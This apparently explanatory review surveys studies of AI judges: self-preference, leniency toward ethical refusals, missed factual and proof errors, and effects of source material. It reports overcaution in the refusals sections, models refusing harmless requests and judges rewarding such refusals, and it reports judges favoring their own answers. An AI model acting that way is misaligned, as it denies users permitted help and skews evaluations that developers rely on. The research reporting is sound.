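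On maths problems it had got wrong, the small model Llama-3.2-3B preferred its own wrong answer 30.6% of the time and other models' wrong answers 35.7% of the time, so its mistakes evidently didn't come from favoring itself. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answer 62.0% of the time and other models' wrong answers 42.7% of the time, a gap of 19.3 points based on only 50 questions.

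Subtracting this control left only 10.4% of the originally measured self-preference across all the experiments. In 44% of the experiments, the judge showed no self-preference or favored other models. The remaining gaps may not be favoritism either, since a judge may find its own wrong answer more convincing than another model's because it would make the same error again.

### Judges that mark themselves down

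Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead looked for pairs of equally good answers. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. They then counted how often each model picked its own answer in both presentation orders and subtracted a baseline calculated from pairs of other models' answers.

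Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers and three showed almost no preference.

| Judge | Picked its own answer in both orders | Baseline | Self-preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +23 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +4 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −23 |

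Some of the low figures mean little, because Kimi-K2-Thinking and three other models barely beat chance even when one answer was clearly superior. These models may not have been judging the answers at all. But Grok-4-Fast, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the superior answer 82% to 85% of the time.

The baseline adjusts for how consistent a judge is, but it can't remove the judge's general tastes, as Yang and colleagues intended it to. It counts each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the one to pick, so it equals about half the rate at which the judge makes the same choice in both orders. A judge that likes bullet points and uses them in its own answers would still seem to favor itself.

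The measure also depends on GPT-5 and Gemini scoring the answers fairly. If they overrate Claude's answers, Claude will seem biased against its own answers when it correctly picks a rival's. As a check, three human experts grouped answers by quality, and their groups matched the automatic labels for 79.8% of pairs in a sample chosen to be difficult.

### Does the judge know whose answer it is?

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the test by having models judge selections of text that none of them had written. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were given the same list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients. Each model chose 20 ingredients for a story and did this 30 times. Every model then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities. The selections still differed enough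 that a simple program could identify which model had made them half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

Seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the harshness of the judges, and leaving out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

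They then labeled some selections as the judge's own and others as another language model's, and half the labels were false. Selections marked as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher, and it made no difference whether the label was true. Claude Opus 4.7 raised scores for selections marked as its own without lowering the others, and GPT-5.5 lowered scores for selections marked as another model's without raising its own.

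The "own" label had a less uniform effect when the judges rated research proposals on a 10-point scale. It raised the overall score by about 0.2 points but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1.

These results don't contradict the evidence on familiarity. A list of ingredients gives a judge no familiar wording, so a judge that showed no self-preference here might still favor its own prose. Chae and colleagues also had no human ratings. But the effect of the labels shows that a judge can favor an answer solely because of its supposed author, which matters when a system tells a model that it is reviewing its own work.

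### Why one judge can give both results

Whether a judge favors its own answers also depends on the task. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had judges decide whether answers met individual criteria. When an answer failed a criterion, they measured how often the judge wrongly passed it, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

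On coding tests, where running the code shows whether it is correct, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.78 and GPT-5's was about 20. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, GPT-5's ratio was 1.54 and Claude's was 0.93, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. The medical results are less certain because the standard was a majority vote of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The ratio of 20 compares small error rates, because GPT-5's verdicts on the code tests were 97% accurate. GPT-5 probably also failed only the hardest tests, where mistakes are difficult to spot. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty, but the ratio of 20 doesn't include that control.

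In the study by Yang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored its own code, showed no clear preference on medical criteria and marked itself down on general questions. Results from one task are therefore a poor guide to how a judge will treat its own answers on others.

### Reducing self-preference

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce self-preference by instructing the judge to pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won most of these categories won overall. Among four judges that strongly favored themselves, this cut self-preference by 31.5% on average. Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%, so the other three must have improved by less than 20% on average.

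A panel of judges from different families can also help. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges reduced self-preference on an instruction-following test but didn't eliminate it. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of outcomes differed between a panel balanced across their four families and panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates.

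## Do AI judges rate refusals higher than users do?

AI judges, like people, usually prefer an answer to a refusal. But when a model declines a request on ethical grounds, such as harm or illegality, several judges have penalized it less than users do. These judges have been no more lenient than users when the model declines because it lacks an ability or data.

### Ethical and technical refusals on Chatbot Arena

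The main evidence comes from Pasch. He used only Arena comparisons with a single prompt, because in longer conversations users may change their aim or try to talk a model out of refusing. He sorted the answers with a classifier he had built for *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025) from 3,500 answers he labeled by hand. It separates ethical refusals from technical ones, and both from disclaimers, which state a concern or limitation but still answer at least part of the question.

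The classifier found 2,655 ethical and 3,202 technical refusals among nearly 100,000 answers. It is 88% accurate, so it put some answers in the wrong category, but these errors affect users and judges alike because both judged the same answers.

| | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusals: won / lost / tied | 8% / 51% / 41% | 31% / 50% / 19% | 27% / 58% / 15% |
| Technical refusals: won / lost / tied | 16% / 46% / 39% | 27% / 59% / 14% | 24% / 66% / 9% |
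| Ordinary answers: won / lost / tied | 36% / 33% / 31% | 46% / 44% / 9% | 50% / 47% / 3% |
| Ethical refusals won, ties left out | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusals won, ties left out | 26% | 31% | 27% |

GPT-4o picked ethical refusals as the winner nearly four times as often as users did, but both picked them as the loser equally often. Users called many more ties than GPT-4o, and nearly all of that difference went to wins for the refusal.

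GPT-4o and Llama both call fewer ties than users do on every kind of answer, so the raw win rates exaggerate the gap between judges and users. For ethical refusals, the gap in win rate is 24 points for GPT-4o and 18 for Llama when ties are left out, but 12 and 6 points when each tie counts as half a win.

Some ties were probably between two refusals, which can't show whether a judge prefers refusing to answering. Pasch's regressions therefore control for whether the other answer also refused, along with each answer's length and how closely its text resembles the prompt. With these controls, an ethical refusal lowered an answer's win rate by 32 points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. If ties count as half a win, the penalties are about 30, 9 and 20 points, so the way ties are counted doesn't by itself explain the gap between users and the AI judges.

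Technical refusals lowered the win rate by 20 points with users and with GPT-4o, and by 29 points with Llama. Users therefore penalized ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both judges penalized technical refusals more. Ethical disclaimers made little difference, since answers with one won about half of their decided comparisons with users and with both judges.

The effect on a ranking of models would usually be small, because only 2.7% of the answers were ethical refusals. A model that refused one prompt in ten on ethical grounds would gain about two points in overall win rate if GPT-4o judged the answers instead of users.

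### Newer judges

The 2025 judges in the concept-discovery study differ from one another. Three of the contrasts Wedgwood and colleagues found between answers involve refusals or disclaimers.

The win-rate difference for fulfilling a potentially sensitive request rather than refusing it was about four points lower for Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for people. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were closer to people. For fulfilling an inappropriate or harmful request rather than refusing on safety or ethical grounds, the difference was about six points lower for both Claude and GPT-5.1 than for people. When one answer expressed a personal stance and the other mentioned the limitations of an AI, Claude was the only judge to favor the answer that mentioned limitations.

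A six-point gap on this measure is smaller than it sounds, because each changed verdict lowers the win rate for one type of answer, complying or refusing, and raises it for the other. If people picked the complying answer 60% of the time and a judge picked it 57% of the time, the win-rate difference would be 20 points for people and 14 for the judge. By the same rough calculation, Pasch's decided comparisons would give gaps of about 48 points for GPT-4o and 36 for Llama.

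Newer judges may have moved closer to users, but the two studies are too different to establish that. Pasch's classifier identifies explicit refusals, while a discovered feature can also be active on pairs that only loosely match its description. The studies also used different prompts, and neither tested the other's judges.

### Which refusals do judges favor?

Zhang and colleagues studied potentially harmful prompts from MultiPref where annotators disagreed about which answer was better. When one answer complied and the other refused, their AI judge picked the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On 21 WildBench prompts where some models complied and others refused, the benchmark's judge always preferred the complying answer.

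This is consistent with Pasch, whose judges also picked refusals in well under half of decided comparisons. He measured judges against users, but Zhang and colleagues report no human win rate to compare with the 68%. They also excluded pairs on which the annotators agreed, which would include the clearest cases for refusing and for complying.

When both answers refused, the judge had strong preferences about how.

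| Property that only one of the two refusals had | That refusal won | That refusal lost |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages professional help | 77% | 12% |
| Suggests a solution | 74% | 22% |
| Criticizes the request or the user's values | 65% | 25% |
| Says plainly that it can't comply at all | 22% | 71% |

These properties may occur together, since a refusal that criticizes a request may also offer more advice. The success of critical refusals still matters because they are common. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that most models give ethical reasons for refusing, which shifts the blame onto the user.

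People also dislike flat refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated five kinds of response, from flat refusal to full compliance. They rated flat refusals lowest and refusals that gave a reason somewhat higher. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), adding explanations to infrequent refusals raised average satisfaction with those refusals from 1.23 to 1.91.

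The clearest disagreement in *Let Them Down Easy!* was over partial compliance, which gives general information about the topic but nothing the user could act on. It hurt people's positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. But five reward models and a GPT-4o judge, given the same kinds of response, often ranked partial compliance last. The low rankings may be reasonable, since the researchers defined partial compliance as deliberately vague and as giving an illusion of cooperation, and a reader who noticed this might prefer an open refusal.

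### Violence and regulated advice

How much a judge favors refusals probably also depends on the kind of harm. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six judges 356 English prompts with answers by GPT-4o-mini. Fifty-six prompts concerned violence, crime, self-harm and similar dangers. The other 300 asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people, such as whether to hire someone. The judges answered several yes-or-no questions about each response. The table shows their agreement with one another as Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance level.

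| Question | Violence and similar dangers | Regulated advice and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Does the response refuse? | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Is it helpful? | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Is it safe? | 0.60 | −0.04 |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.52 | 0.13 |

The 0.40 for refusals is misleading, because GPT-4o-mini almost never refused to give advice and the judges agreed on 99.8% of the refusal labels. The judges did disagree about safety, with Claude Haiku 4.5 labeling most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields, while most other judges accepted most of it.

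A judge that considers all such advice unsafe would presumably prefer a refusal to a careful answer about a loan, and the other judges would not. The study had no human ratings, so it can't show which judge's ratings are closer to people's. It does suggest that a single average for leniency towards refusals will hide large differences between topics.

The judges' labels for warnings have a further weakness. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read a sample of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts and found that it detected what an answer contained more reliably than what was missing. For example, it accepted confident one-line predictions of a person's credit score without a warning.

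### Why would judges be more lenient?

Pasch suggests that safety training causes the leniency. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a model trained this way may also approve of refusals when it acts as a judge. This would explain why the leniency covers ethical refusals but not technical ones. Pasch notes that he didn't observe the training and can't establish the cause. If safety training is responsible, its effect must vary a lot between models, because Gemini 3 Flash's ratings of refusals didn't stand out from people's the way Claude Sonnet 4.5's did.

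Alternatively, judges may respond to the tone of a refusal rather than to the decision to refuse. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested this by adding one opening sentence to an answer that apologized and said the model couldn't respond. They left the rest of the answer unchanged, so the model still did what the user had asked. They then asked 11 judges which version was safer, or whether the two were equally safe.

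Both of the models Pasch used as judges favored the version with the apology. Its wins exceeded its losses by 83 percentage points with GPT-4o as the judge and by 66 with Llama 3 70B. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, and Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49 points. The effect was much smaller when the two answers came from different models. In that case, adding the apology to all of one model's answers raised its win rate by 13 points with GPT-4o and 6 with Llama.

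Tone could therefore explain part of the gap, since GPT-4o was both the more affected judge in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study and the more lenient one in Pasch's data. But Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked about safety, whereas Pasch asked which answer was better. An apology also can't easily explain why the judges were lenient only towards ethical refusals, since technical refusals often begin with "I'm sorry" too.

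The judging prompt may also matter. Pasch used the 2023 MT-Bench prompt, whose criteria don't mention harm. The judge's training may lead it to factor harm into its ratings anyway.

*Let Them Down Easy!* offers indirect evidence that judges consider harm when they know about it. The researchers wrote innocent-looking requests, such as one for classic jokes, and added either a harmless motive (compiling a humor book) or a malicious one (finding jokes to use against a group of people). With the malicious motive, most of the reward models and judges they tested switched from preferring full or partial compliance to preferring refusals. But the experiment changed the request, not the grading instructions, so a more direct test would be to have one judge grade Pasch's pairs twice, first considering only what the user wants and then also considering harm to others.

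The difference may be between the person who asked and everyone else, rather than between people and AI, as all three explanations assume. Arena's voters wrote the prompts, so each refusal denied them something they had asked for, while the judge had no stake in the answer. Other people reading the same pairs might also be more forgiving of refusals than the voters were. Pasch's data can't rule this out, because the only human verdict on each pair came from the person who wrote the prompt.

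### What refusals cost in engagement

A user loses nothing by voting against a refusal, so the vote may not reflect how much the refusal mattered to them. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) instead measured whether users kept talking to a chatbot after it refused.

Comparing all refused users with all others would be misleading, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the reply. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers it. Kireyev used this variation to compare many conversations with similar prompts, with a statistical model to adjust for the remaining differences in content and risk. For example, two users sent Vicuna-13b an identical request for a violent gangster speech. The user who got a refusal left, and the one who got an answer wrote again. For Koala-13b, Kireyev's method reduced the apparent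 effect of a refusal from 21 points to 3.

Thirteen combinations of a model and a set of conversations had precise enough data. In seven, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would write again by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, compared with 9.8 points for the January 2024 version. The drop also depended on the users. A refusal by GPT-4o lowered the chance by 7.6 points in ordinary traffic but by only 2.9 in a sample chosen for risky prompts.

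These figures measure users' behavior, not whether the refusal was right. Writing again isn't a reliable sign of satisfaction. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated the request or pushed it further. Users who get a complete answer may also leave because they have what they need. Kireyev warns that companies could misuse his method to raise engagement by refusing fewer harmful requests, and says they should weigh the downsides of refusals against the harm they prevent.

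### Should a judge agree with users about refusals?

Users may undervalue refusals that protect other people. If someone asks for a message to harass a colleague, only the person asking votes on the response. Participants in *Let Them Down Easy!* preferred full compliance even when the researchers had assigned them a malicious motive, although they were only playing a role. Pasch adds that some services have young or vulnerable users, or legal duties that an individual user has no reason to care about. On this view, a judge that matched users' votes would rate refusals too low.

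User satisfaction can also be a poor guide to technical refusals. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* found that people were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals, perhaps because they didn't always know which answers were made up. A judge that shared this preference would reward a model for making up facts.

But judges may also reward needless caution. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests, such as a novelist's question about poisons, and developers have less reason to fix this if judges are lenient towards these refusals. Pasch worries about a feedback loop in which judges reward refusals during both training and testing, and the models' standards gradually replace those of users. Developers who relied on the same judges to check the result would have trouble noticing this.

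Pasch takes no side on whether GPT-4o's leniency toward refusals is justified, and his data can't settle it because refusals were classified from the answer alone. A refusal to help build a bomb and a refusal to discuss a historical bombing both count as ethical refusals. The leniency would be easy to defend if GPT-4o's extra wins for refusals came mostly from dangerous requests, but it would be a fault if they came mostly from harmless ones. To find out, researchers would need people who didn't write the prompts to label how harmful each request was, and then measure the gap separately for harmful and harmless requests.

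## Which factual errors do AI judges miss or invent?

Many disagreements between AI judges and people are about whether an answer is correct. A judge can accept a wrong answer, reject a right one, or flag the wrong passage as the error. Judges from 2025 and earlier were often too lenient. The newest judges both accept wrong answers and reject right ones, and which mistake is more common depends on how many of the answers are wrong and what else the judge is given to read.

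### How a judge can miss most errors and still look accurate

In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, calling a piece invalid if it made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

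Most of the judges recognized over 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so these misses barely affect overall agreement. For a judge with exactly those two rates,

agreement = 0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25 = 0.91

A judge that approved all the feedback without reading it would score 0.925. Cohen's kappa is a more informative measure, and the AI judge's kappa is about 0.24. If half of the feedback were invalid, the AI judge would agree with people only about 60% of the time.

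Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, more than any other judge, but recognized only 83.8% of the valid feedback, fewer than any other. By the same calculation, its agreement with people would be about 82%. A developer who picked a judge by that measure would therefore not choose Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it caught the most invalid feedback.

A lenient judge also makes models look more alike than they are. If g is the share of a model's answers that are valid, v⁺ the share of valid answers the judge accepts and v⁻ the share of invalid answers it rejects, the judge will accept

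P = g × v⁺ + (1 − g) × (1 − v⁻)

A judge that approves 96% of valid feedback but rejects only 25% of invalid feedback will approve 94% of the feedback from a model that is valid 92.5% of the time, and 90% from a model that is valid only 71% of the time.

Jain and colleagues used this formula to correct the judges. With human labels for five models, they estimated each judge's two rates and predicted the true share of valid feedback to within 1.2 percentage points. They also tried a simpler rule that rejects any feedback that at least 4 of the 14 judges call invalid. This caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote.

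The correction assumes that a judge is equally lenient towards every model, which may not be true. In *GTBench* (2026), a set of graph theory problems, GPT-4o judged 82% of GPT-5's answers correct, and human experts judged 81% correct. For Mistral Large 3, the figures were 27% and 12%, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both were 9%.

### Mathematical proofs

Proofs are a harder test, because one bad step can invalidate an argument that otherwise reads well. For *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts and seven AI judges graded the same proofs, which five models wrote for 272 university-level problems. The table shows results for three of the judges. Its approximate figures are calculated from the other figures.

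| | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | | |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was closest to the experts', but mainly because its errors partly cancelled out. It wrongly passed about 13% of all proofs and wrongly failed about 8%.

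Newer judges seem to let fewer flawed proofs through. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) collected attempts at research-level problems in number theory. Mathematicians and three AI judges (Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna) graded 137 proofs as correct, partial or having major issues. The AI judges gave the same grade as the mathematicians 66.2% of the time (kappa 0.50), a more lenient grade 20.0% of the time and a stricter one 13.9% of the time.

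In 7.1% of their verdicts, the judges called a proof correct when the mathematicians hadn't. No single grade from the mathematicians covered more than 39.4% of the proofs, so they must have found fault with at least 60.6%. The judges therefore passed at most 12% of the flawed proofs as correct, compared with 38% for GPT-5.2 Pro on QEDBENCH.

The two studies used different problems and grading scales, so this is only a rough sign of progress. The mathematicians also consulted AI summaries of the proofs and used an AI coding assistant, which may have brought their grades closer to the AI judges'. On the other hand, these three judges were not their developers' strongest models.

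Sorani and colleagues also tried to improve the judges by giving them summaries of each proof and its supporting code, with lists of possible problems. On proofs, this mostly made the judges stricter. Wrongly passed proofs fell from 7.1% to 4.9% of verdicts, but the share of verdicts that were too strict rose from 13.9% to 18.0%, and agreement fell slightly to 63.3%. On code, agreement rose from 54.2% to 63.3%. Without the summaries, the judges had done no better on code than if they had always given the mathematicians' most common grade.

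Voting rules involve a similar trade-off. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that accepted proofs were more likely to be sound when every judge had to approve them, but that a majority vote accepted more of the sound proofs.

Disagreement between experts doesn't fully explain these gaps. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to six olympiad problems and had two experts grade the results from 0 to 7. The weighted kappa between the two experts was 0.76, and none of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts that well.

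### When leniency turns into strictness

The same judge can be too lenient in one field and too strict in another. On QEDBENCH's combinatorics problems, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were on average 0.36 above the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1, and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 above. On complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's scores were 0.14 below the experts' and Grok 4's were 0.15 below.

Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts in complex analysis accept proofs that skip standard steps, while AI judges require every step to be written out. They think judges reward combinatorics proofs that merely look rigorous. *SLMJury* (2026) offers some support for the first explanation. Some of the correct solutions to competition maths problems that small judges rejected used unusual notation or an unusual derivation.

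But a judge's direction can also flip just because the share of sound proofs changes. Suppose a judge passes 39.6% of flawed proofs and fails 12.3% of sound ones in every field, which were DeepSeek-V3's overall rates. If p is the share of proofs that are sound, then

judge's pass rate − experts' pass rate = 0.396 × (1 − p) − 0.123 × p

The judge's pass rate matches the share of sound proofs when that share is 76%. If only 30% are sound, its pass rate is 24 percentage points too high, and if 95% are sound, it is 10 points too low. The models that wrote the proofs did poorly on combinatorics, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 27.3% of the problems, and very well on complex analysis. Some of the shift from passing too many proofs in combinatorics to passing too few in complex analysis could therefore occur even if the judges treated both fields alike. To find out whether they do, researchers would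 need to compare the judges' error rates on flawed and sound proofs within each field.

When Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second, stricter rubric that penalized using advanced theorems without derivation, its correlation with the experts barely changed, going from 0.69 to 0.67. They conclude that the model's built-in standard of rigor largely overrides the rubric. However, the experts had graded with the more permissive rubric, so following the stricter one faithfully might also have lowered the correlation.

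### Judging without the source

A judge that sees only the answer cannot detect many factual errors. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, 2026) had judges check the same answers with and without the source material the answers were supposed to follow, such as a news article or retrieved passages.

In one example, a user asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The answering system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to tell, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge given only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts, because the answer was fluent, cautious and self-consistent. When also given the passages, the judge flagged the error.

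The researchers then tested judges on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it doesn't flag. A score of 0.5 is chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it scored lower without the documents than Flash did with them.

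Looking harder for contradictions within the answer didn't help find errors either, since the errors contradicted the source. When Kumar and colleagues added a program that looked for internal contradictions, the share of errors found fell from 65% to 30%, though false alarms also fell, from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer.

Without a source, a judge may rely on what it learned in training. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when it was given only the answer, but 54% when it was also given the question. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to generate its own answer and mark down any that differed. The two prompts were also worded differently, which may also have contributed to the gap. When the judge was given the supporting facts, it flagged 15%.

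Given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the text, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source. But when the researchers substituted a source from another question, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. On long documents, even the correct source raised balanced accuracy only slightly, from 0.689 to 0.700.

### Marking the wrong passage

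An AI judge can correctly reject a flawed answer for the wrong reason. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 400 answers in which human annotators had marked 562 errors. They used two methods to count how many of these errors Gemini 2.5 Flash had found.

| How a complaint counts as finding the error | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| It quotes text that overlaps the marked error | 95% | 92% |
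| A small language model decides that it identifies the marked error | 65% | 91% |

The source made no clear difference by the first count. But without the source, the judge quoted so much of each answer that its quotes nearly always overlapped the error, even if its complaint was about something else. The second count is more meaningful, though it depends on a language model's decisions, which no person checked. A second model agreed with 92% to 96% of those decisions in a sample.

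The three judges also flagged correct text, which confirms that they were often guessing. In answers with no errors, they flagged 73% to 80% of the text when they did not have the source and 25% to 57% when they did. These rates are probably higher than a single run would produce, because they combine the flags from three runs of each judge.

In news summaries, giving the judge the source article mainly reduced false alarms. Without the article, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 93% of the sentences with errors and 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% and 31%.

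### When a reference answer helps

Many developers give the judge a reference answer instead of the source. Kumar and colleagues compared the two on news summaries and on questions with a single right answer. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| The judge also sees | News summaries | Questions with one right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| A reference answer | 0.552 | 0.919 |
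| The source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Both | 0.618 | 0.903 |

An article can be summarized well in many ways, so an accurate sentence may mention something the reference summary leaves out. The judge tended to call such sentences unsupported, even when it also had the article. Adding the reference raised the share of correct sentences it flagged from 31% to 70%. Questions with one right answer don't have this problem, since a correct answer will often repeat the reference. The comparison used only one judge, so other models may rely less on the reference.

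Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found something similar with answers about Korean fire-safety law. In *Beyond Case Law*, they asked GPT-4o to judge its own answers against official ones from the National Fire Agency. Two of the researchers judged the same answers, and GPT-4o agreed with them on 88.3%.

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

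These figures are shares of all the answers. GPT-4o rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct and accepted 3% of those they considered incorrect. Most of the wrong rejections happened when the official answer was short and GPT-4o marked an answer down for giving more detail. The instructions also required an answer to be "sufficiently comprehensive", which may explain why GPT-4o rejected some correct but brief answers.

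References and explicit criteria seem to help AI judges most when they settle most of the question. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tested answers about the EU's AI Act against written criteria, and a human reviewer agreed with all 50 sampled decisions by the judge. In *LegalScope* (2026), the judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.91 on law exam questions with reference answers, but at only 0.31 on real cases. The real cases came from just 10 prompts, and lawyers may also disagree more about them.

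### The Polish procurement exam

GPT-4o, the model that was too strict about fire-safety law, also showed the most extreme leniency. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three models take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model had to write a legal ruling. The official examining committee graded the rulings out of 100, with 50 needed to pass, and GPT-4o graded them separately.

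| Ruling written by | Total, committee | Total, GPT-4o | Use of legal provisions, committee | Use of legal provisions, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

GPT-4o had the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis, but it still did not catch provisions that were misapplied or didn't exist. It also graded the rulings almost the same, although the committee considered Bielik's far worse than the others. The grades were much closer on language, where GPT-4o gave each ruling 8 points out of 10 and the committee gave 7, 7 and 3. The committee members said the best ruling looked professional until they read it carefully.

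The committee knew that AI had written the rulings, which may have made it harsher, but this is unlikely to explain gaps of 51 to 77 points. The comparison covers only three rulings and one AI judge from 2024, so it can't show how current AI judges would grade such an exam.

GPT-4o may have been strict in one study and lenient in the other because the tasks differed. For fire-safety law, it compared one short answer with another and gave a yes or no, so any mismatch could count against the answer. For the Polish exam, it had to follow a long argument and award points for its parts, so a ruling could earn many points just by having the expected parts.

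### When the supplied record is incomplete

An incomplete record can stop a judge from finding an error that it could find by reading the documents. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with 48 technical standards for the internet that newer ones had replaced. They wrote answers that wrongly cited the old standard as current. The judges saw the title, date and summary of both standards, and sometimes a line from a record of replacements.

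With a correct record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements, so the record listed 24 outdated standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
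|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

With the "in force" record, the judges missed 77 errors and passed 75 of them without any complaint. They still missed most of the errors with the wording "no replacement recorded", which was literally true.

The answer format may partly explain why the judges didn't report these errors. When the researchers let judges report that the record conflicted with the documents, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 errors, and the other judges did so for at most three.

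When warned about the record, every judge except Gemma again caught most of the errors the record had made it miss, but false alarms also returned. Shah and colleagues included 48 correct answers citing a standard that a newer one had updated but not replaced. With the "in force" record, GPT-5.5 and Gemini wrongly called none of these answers outdated. With the warning added, they flagged 8 and 6, the same numbers as with no record. The warning seems to have made them disregard the record rather than weigh it against the documents.

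A developer could instead check the record with ordinary software and have the judge read the documents without the record. The software would catch every replacement in the record, and Gemini would have caught 23 of the 24 missing from it. Gemini's false alarms would remain, but they all involved standards with nearly identical titles, so a person could check those cases first.

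## Does the gap grow in other languages and cultures?

AI judges often, but not always, disagree with people more outside English and outside the United States. What a developer can do about it depends on the cause. A judge may handle the language poorly, or handle it well but lack knowledge of the culture, and better models could fix either problem. But a judge's ratings may also reflect one population's values where another's differ, and then no judge can agree with both.

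### Safety tests in ten languages

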